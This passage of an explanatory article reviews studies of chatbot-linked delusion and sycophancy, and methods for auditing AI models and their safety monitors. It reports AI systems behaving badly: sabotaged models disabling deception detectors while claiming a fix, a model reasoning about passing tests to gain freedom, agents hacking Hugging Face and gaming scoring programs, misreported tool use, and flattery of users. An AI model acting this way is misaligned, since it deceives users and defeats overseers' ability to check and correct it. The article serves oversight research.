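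To look for a trend, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps those longer. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide. The increase also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people discussed can't fully explain it.

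Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings were lower than average where users seemed to have acted against their values, but not where they seemed to have adopted a false belief. That makes sense, since people who believe something false don't know they have a reason to complain. For the same reason, users' ratings are not a reliable way to find this kind of harm.

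### Nineteen people who said they were harmed

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected complete logs from 19 users who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm. Many of the users came through a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. The logs contained 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o.

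After reading samples, the team wrote a codebook with 28 labels. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted a label, using the three preceding messages as context. On 560 messages that the team also labeled itself, Gemini's kappa with the human majority was 0.566, not much below the 0.613 between the human coders.

By these labels, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and in 37.5% it told users that they or their ideas had great significance. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Users who were already attached may have been both more romantic and more talkative, so this doesn't show that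 romance kept people talking.

Some of these results depend on how the codebook defines sycophancy. It includes replies that summarize what the user has just said, which made up 36.3% of the chatbot's messages. Therapists also do this, to show they are listening. The paper gives the overall share of sycophantic messages as more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. That share would be smaller if the codebook left out summaries.

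Two of the labels were so sensitive that team members read every message Gemini had flagged with them. They confirmed 69 of 81 messages as expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, but only 82 of 133 as expressing violent thoughts, even though both flags required a score of at least 9.

This is a rare direct measurement of the problem in the table above. Assuming users wrote about half of all the messages, Gemini wrongly flagged only about one user message in 3,800 as violent, yet 38% of its flags were wrong. At the same error rate, it would report violent thoughts in 0.026% of messages from traffic with no violent users, about half the 0.05% that OpenAI reported for suicidal thoughts. Ordinary chats probably contain fewer confusing messages than these logs, so the error rate might be lower there. The team didn't read every message Gemini didn't flag, so nobody knows how many violent messages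 it missed.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, with a third of cases in a chart and the introduction but 17% in the main text. The lower figure may be a slip, since the chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases. Moore and colleagues also say in one passage that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that 15 did.

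These percentages describe a group that the researchers chose because something had gone wrong. They left out logs without signs of delusion, so all 19 had such signs because of how they were selected. They also had no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much and came to no harm, so it's unclear whether flattery and claims of sentience set these conversations apart or are common among heavy users.

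Unlike the two companies' studies, the study has evidence from outside the chats. Journalists had investigated what happened to some of the participants, and a separate interview study included many of them. Both supported the accounts of events in the logs.

### 0.07% and 0.076%

The three studies infer different things from different kinds of text:

| Study | What is in the text | What it suggests about the person | What could confirm it |
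|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Wording that matches a guide to warning signs | They may be ill, suicidal or too attached | An assessment by a clinician |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude confirms a claim or makes a decision, and the user accepts it | They may believe something false or act against their values | Facts about the claim, and a later interview |
| Moore and colleagues | Declarations of love, talk of a conscious chatbot, grand theories | They may sincerely believe these things | Interviews and reporting, available for some |

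OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania and Anthropic's 0.076% for severe distortion of reality measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users in a week whose messages showed signs of illness, while Anthropic counted conversations and looked mainly at whether Claude had confirmed a delusion or made something up. If Claude gently contradicted a user in a manic episode, the user would count under OpenAI's definition, but the conversation would not count under Anthropic's.

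A rate also depends on whether it counts users, conversations or messages. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations a week, and one of them has a single worrying conversation. That is 0.1% of users but 0.01% of conversations. If all ten of that person's conversations are worrying, both figures are 0.1%. Moore and colleagues' 15.5% is a share of messages from people already known to have been in trouble, so it can't be converted into a share of all users or all conversations.

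A weekly figure doesn't show how many people a problem affects over time. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are always different people. Finding out would require tracking the same users from week to week, which none of these studies did. When someone stops writing about suicide, a log can't show whether they have recovered, died or switched to another chatbot.

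The two studies found similar conversations. Anthropic's clusters and the 19 volunteered logs both include users who believe they have a cosmic mission, chatbots that confirm it, romances with the chatbot, and elaborate rituals to preserve "their" AI from one session to the next. The Anthropic study covers Claude and used a Claude model to apply its labels, while the other covers mostly ChatGPT and used Gemini. The people also came from different places, so this pattern is unlikely to come from one company's model or one team's codebook. It is much less certain how common the pattern is.

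### Who could check the figures

The easiest check would be to review flags by hand, as Moore and colleagues did. If clinicians read the chats of 500 randomly chosen users whom OpenAI had flagged for suicidal planning and agreed with 300 of the flags, the estimated share of users would fall from 0.15% to 0.09%. This would remove most of the doubt about false flags, but it wouldn't reveal the people the system had missed, and only OpenAI can supply the chats.

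Outsiders can check the methods more easily than the results. Anthropic published the prompts it used to rate disempowerment, and Moore and colleagues released their codebook and labelling program. Another company could run either on its own traffic, and a university could try them on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. But nobody outside Anthropic can reread the 1.5 million chats from December 2025, and Anthropic may no longer be able to either, because it keeps chats for a limited time. The summaries that protect users' privacy also prevent readers from tracing a description back to what a user wrote.

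Moore and colleagues propose that companies use secure repositories to share anonymised cases, both borderline and confirmed harm, with independent researchers and public health authorities. Borderline cases would be particularly valuable because the estimated rate of a rare problem depends heavily on how a system labels the chats that only resemble it.

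## How are the model and its monitor audited?

If an operator's monitor flags fewer conversations this month than last, the model may be attracting less misuse, or the monitor may be missing more of it. The operator has to audit both to find out. An audit of the model measures how it behaves, such as how often it would help someone like the man with the balcony picture. An audit of the monitor measures how many conversations like his it failed to flag.

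### A fault put there on purpose

An auditor who finds nothing wrong can't tell whether the model is sound or the audit is weak. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues addressed this with an *auditing game*, in which researchers train a fault into a model and other people try to find it. Their model had learned to exploit errors in the programs that score replies during training, and to conceal this.

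Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective. The three successful teams could examine the training data and the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages. This was one game with four teams, and the successful teams had both kinds of access, so the result is weak evidence about which kind mattered.

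Asking the model directly about its goals revealed little, because it had learned to deny them. Having it write the user's side of a conversation can work better, because training a model to keep a secret as the assistant may not stop it from revealing the secret as the user.

### Fifty-six models that rarely confess

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an agent as the auditor, since it can start afresh each time. They trained 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, into copies of Meta's Llama 3.3. Combining two ways of instilling each behaviour with two ways of training the models not to confess produced 56 models.

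The agent, a Claude Haiku 4.5 model, questioned each one and then made ten guesses about what was wrong. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows how often runs succeeded with different tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus records of earlier automated audits | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |
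| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper that gets the model to continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |

Models altered to be more honest often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on false leads. Tools that read activations helped with some models, but the best methods used only text.

The helpers mattered because the agent used its tools poorly. In two thirds of the runs where it could prompt the model to continue plain text, it never did.

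How a model acquired its fault also made a large difference. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received stronger training against confessing. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group a real fault would resemble, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults that arise by accident may be more diffuse and harder to find.

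The benchmark also doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so it measures something like recall and provides little evidence of how often such an agent would flag a harmless model.

### Automated conversations with Petri

The earlier audits in the table came from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a free tool that tests a model through long conversations. An audit runs as follows:

1. A researcher writes a *seed instruction*, which describes a situation to test. One could read: "Play a man who wants to find a woman who has blocked him, and reveal this slowly."
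2. An auditor model invents the details, including any files and tools, and talks to the model under test.
3. If the model refuses, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another approach.
4. A judge model picks out the important passages and scores the transcript on 36 measures, such as deceiving the user.
5. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models each served as both auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family.

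Anthropic says the scores are rarely useful in absolute terms because they depend on the mix of scenarios. They are better for comparing models, but even then the result can depend on conversation length. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used Petri to compare models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, measuring how much concern rose over the original model on a 10-point scale. In conversations of up to 30 turns, concern rose slightly less with one filtering method than with no filtering (0.09 points compared with 0.13). With up to 10 turns, it rose slightly more (0.31 compared with 0.26). These differences are small, and an operator that ran only one of the tests might have read too much into the result.

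The scenarios can also mislead. Some models tried to report their fictional employers for plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. They seem to have been responding partly to how the story was structured, so a model's behavior in a dramatic scenario may be a poor guide to its behavior in ordinary conversations.

### Catching three saboteurs

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested auditing on three Claude models they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. When a user asked one of the models to repair a crashing safety monitor, it made the functions that detect deception return empty lists and reported that the service was fixed.

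A researcher then had two hours to tell these three from two harmless models, using about 2,100 Petri transcripts. He classified all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve about once in 32 attempts. The automated audit alone exposed only one saboteur. In its summaries and average scores, the other two looked much like the harmless models.

Petri's notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but the sabotage was no longer apparent once the software combined thousands of them. The harmless models also behaved erratically at times, which raised their averages. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An operator that watches only averages could miss the worst cases in the same way.

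Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained these saboteurs to hide, so the result is only weak evidence about models that do hide. It is still useful to know that the audit passes this easier test.

### When a test looks like a test

One of the saboteurs refused an order to release another model without permission. An auditor who scored only the action would have given it credit, but its written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and noted that, if this was a test, refusing might win it more freedom later.

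*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) measured how recognisable OpenAI's tests are. The researchers showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real traffic. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of transcripts from six kinds of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The cues that gave the tests away included exam-style questions.

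This shows that a model can recognize a test when asked to look for one, but the model being tested may not have noticed. To find out, the researchers searched its chain of thought, which mentioned being evaluated in 26.8% of the tests for scheming but in only 0.018% of real conversations. The model may suspect a test more often than this, since activation readouts suggest that models sometimes do so without writing it down. OpenAI says that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

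A model that behaves better when a conversation looks like a test will appear safer in testing than it is. Harder tests don't fix this, and may be easier for the model to recognise.

### Answering last month's conversations again

Williams and colleagues' remedy was to build the test out of real conversations:

1. They drew a random sample of users' messages from recent ChatGPT traffic, after removing identifying details.
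2. They kept each conversation up to that message and deleted what came after it.
3. They had the new model write the next reply.
4. Another model checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool.

If the balcony chat were in the sample, the new model would answer with the debt, the blocked number and the picture in its context. The same copy of GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

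The method also gives a forecast that people can check after release. OpenAI's usual tests can't, because they use cases chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* warns that error rates on such cases don't represent average traffic. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 12 times out of 13, compared with 7 out of 13 for the difficult cases.

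The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It did better on the kinds whose frequency changed a lot, where it was more accurate for 8 of 11. Operators most need warning of these large changes, but the overall result didn't support the researchers' prediction that their method would be more accurate than the simpler forecast.

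Its largest error concerned *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attributed most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software. They also found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

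Agents are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage that the test is supposed to predict. In an experiment on employees' coding sessions, the team therefore had another model imitate the tools. When that model had access to the original code and records of earlier tool calls, a GPT-5.4 model could barely tell the simulated session from the real one.

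The method is still likely to miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The method also generates only one reply, so it can't show how the man would have responded to a refusal.

### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly *sycophantic*, a fault its tests had missed. The chatbot flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

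According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a model update generally did well on the standard tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update.

The update reached everyone on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback clearly showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

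The trial with users was a poor check on the update because OpenAI judged it using the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that it had added to the training signals. People often like being agreed with, so a model that had learned to please them would do well in both training and the trial. A trial with more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would have had the same bias.

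OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a release, even when the metrics look good. This seems right, though it is easier to see in hindsight. To judge how much weight a tester's vague unease deserves, we would also need to know how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

### Working out motives from records

Some audits begin only after an AI system has caused harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which studies the risks of AI systems, and one scientist from Redwood Research, another safety group, examine the records on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports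 their findings.

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated used an unsanctioned message board. According to Greenblatt, they found a way to cheat on all the tasks within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it. The investigators inferred this aim from the agents' actions, messages and written reasoning.

That is good evidence of what the agents were working towards, but the investigators couldn't test it on the main model involved. OpenAI had shut that model down and told them its own researchers couldn't use it either. So nobody could rerun it without a scoring program to see whether the attack still happened. OpenAI also limited the inquiry to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

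*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read the text, because there was far too much for its three investigators. One of these models had played a minor part in the incident under investigation. A footnote quoted in a discussion on the forum LessWrong describes a case in which an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description. One model's summary of the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second model, used to check the summary, flagged it as possibly making the agent's actions sound too serious. The investigators saw no specific sign that either model had done this on purpose, but anyone who relied on the summaries would have been misled.

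### Finding what the monitor missed

Auditing the monitor is harder, because the harmful conversations it missed look like all the others in the log. Operators can find some of them through shadow deployment, in which a new monitor runs alongside the old one and reviewers read the chats on which the two disagree. Anthropic did this for a month with its newest classifiers. If only the new monitor flags a set of 2,000 chats and 60 of them are harmful, the old one missed at least 60 harmful chats. This method can't find harmful chats that both monitors missed.

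Staff can also plant test cases. For example, they might write 200 stalking conversations and slip them into the traffic. If the monitor flags 180, its recall on those conversations is 90%. Real stalkers may write differently, so its recall on real cases could be much lower.

People trying to get past the safeguards make better test cases. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a plan to run its monitoring classifiers on traffic from its paid attackers. Because Anthropic knows these people are attacking the system, it can check whether the monitor detects the attacks. But they are after a reward of up to $26,000, and someone planning a real attack may be more patient or more careful.

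Ready-made question sets are less informative. Before release, Anthropic's real-time classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions or answers in one public set on dangerous subjects, 72.3% in another on virology, and 100% in an internal trial about planning an attack. The two lower figures don't necessarily mean the classifiers failed, because the public sets leave out the most dangerous questions and the classifiers aren't meant to block all the others.

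None of these methods measures the monitor's recall on real traffic. To estimate it, somebody has to read a random sample of the chats the monitor did not flag.

Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a service's million conversations, and reviewers find that 1,000 of those are harmful. They then read 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and find nothing harmful. The monitor could still be missing hundreds of harmful conversations, because the reviewers read only about 0.3% of the unflagged ones.

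But if a share p of the unflagged chats is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

With n = 3,000, p is about 0.1%, and 0.1% of 990,000 is 990 missed conversations. Recall could therefore be as low as

1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 990) ≈ 50%.

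It could also be 100%, because the sample is too small to tell. A larger one narrows the range:

| Unflagged chats read, none harmful | Missed conversations, 95% upper bound | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 297 | 77% |
| 30,000 | 99 | 91% |
| 300,000 | 10 | 99% |

Reviewing 30,000 chats at two minutes each would take 1,000 hours, and strangers would read the private conversations of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful chat they read. If they miss half of them, the 990 becomes 1,980 and the lowest recall falls to 34%.

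The operator can find misses with less reading by searching the unflagged chats with the highest scores, where misses are most likely. Suppose the operator takes the top 10,000, reads a random 1,000 of them and finds 20 harmful. That suggests about 200 misses in this group, so recall can't be much above 83%. If these were the only misses, the random sample of 3,000 would more often than not have contained none of them. However, the targeted search doesn't measure how many harmful chats received low scores, so the operator needs the random sample too.

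Finding a miss is useful only if somebody repairs the monitor, and repairs have side effects. Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of known attacks and cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but the false alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The operator has to measure both rates again after every repair.

### What outsiders can see

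Anyone with API access to a model can run Petri on it, and the UK's AI Security Institute used an early version to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders can also imitate OpenAI's simulated deployment with WildChat, the public collection of chats. When Williams and colleagues tried this, their forecasts of which of two models would misbehave more were right about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic were more accurate. Outsiders don't have that traffic, and they usually can't see a model's full chain of thought.

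All of this concerns the model, but an outsider can't audit the monitor in the same way because the unflagged conversations are on the operator's servers. For business customers who keep their own transcripts under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, even Anthropic's staff couldn't read a random sample.

OpenAI opened its internal records for the Hugging Face inquiry, but it chose the scope and could remove material from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also invited them back twice when the first data proved insufficient. An auditor who depends on such invitations still has a reason not to offend the company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log all such incidents and that, ideally, independent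 researchers investigate the most serious ones.

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will require audits from 2028. How much those audits reveal about monitoring will depend on which records the auditors receive. An auditor who received only the written policies and the flagged cases could work out a monitor's precision but not its recall.
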